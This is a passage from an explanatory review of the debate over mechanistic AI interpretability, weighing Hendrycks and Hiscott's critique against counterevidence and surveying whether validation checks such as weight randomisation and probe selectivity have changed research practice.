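In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the programme more broadly. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict molecule by molecule. They doubt that a paragraph can explain a model whose weights fill terabytes, and argue that any short explanation will leave out the unusual cases where the risks lie. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found components for one task, but these worked less well when the format changed slightly.

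The argument about size counts against a short account of a whole model, but not against a short account of a single behaviour. The warning about unusual cases has more support. For example, the rule "discard any repeated name" described GPT-2 well, but failed on prompts that repeated both names.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's historical case is less careful. They count saliency maps as failures of mechanistic interpretability, although Olah had coined that term to distinguish his work from them. They first write that DeepMind was deprioritising the whole field, but later that it was deprioritising only sparse autoencoders. They recommend representation engineering instead, which Hendrycks helped develop and which studies directions, or patterns of activity across many neurons. Directions need the same controls, because the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT's neurons, which the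 essay cites, also appeared in directions. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts acknowledged that outsiders' reactions ranged from scepticism to dismissal, but held that the number of successes was rising fast.

### Evidence of changed practice

There is little direct evidence that a general rule has changed how researchers work. Lin and Liu did not compare papers from before and after any rule. The causal work that came closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard might have developed without their paper, because patching and ablation were spreading anyway.

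Specific tests have had clearer effects. Some researchers now check saliency maps by randomising weights and report selectivity for probes, although no conference required them to. Individual examples do not show how common these practices are. DeepMind's team cut back its work on dictionaries after they performed worse than linear probes. The benchmark comes closest to an enforced standard because all entrants must accept the same measures and hidden questions, but it does not apply to anyone else.

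Researchers can also still easily publish without agreed checks. Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, which relied on preliminary audits, drew wide attention in October 2026, weeks before Goodfire published systematic measurements. At the ACL conference that July, Lan and colleagues had written that the field had no method for auditing interpretability research that was both widely accepted and consistently enforced. In November, Hu and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a general logic for inferring mechanisms from experimental results.
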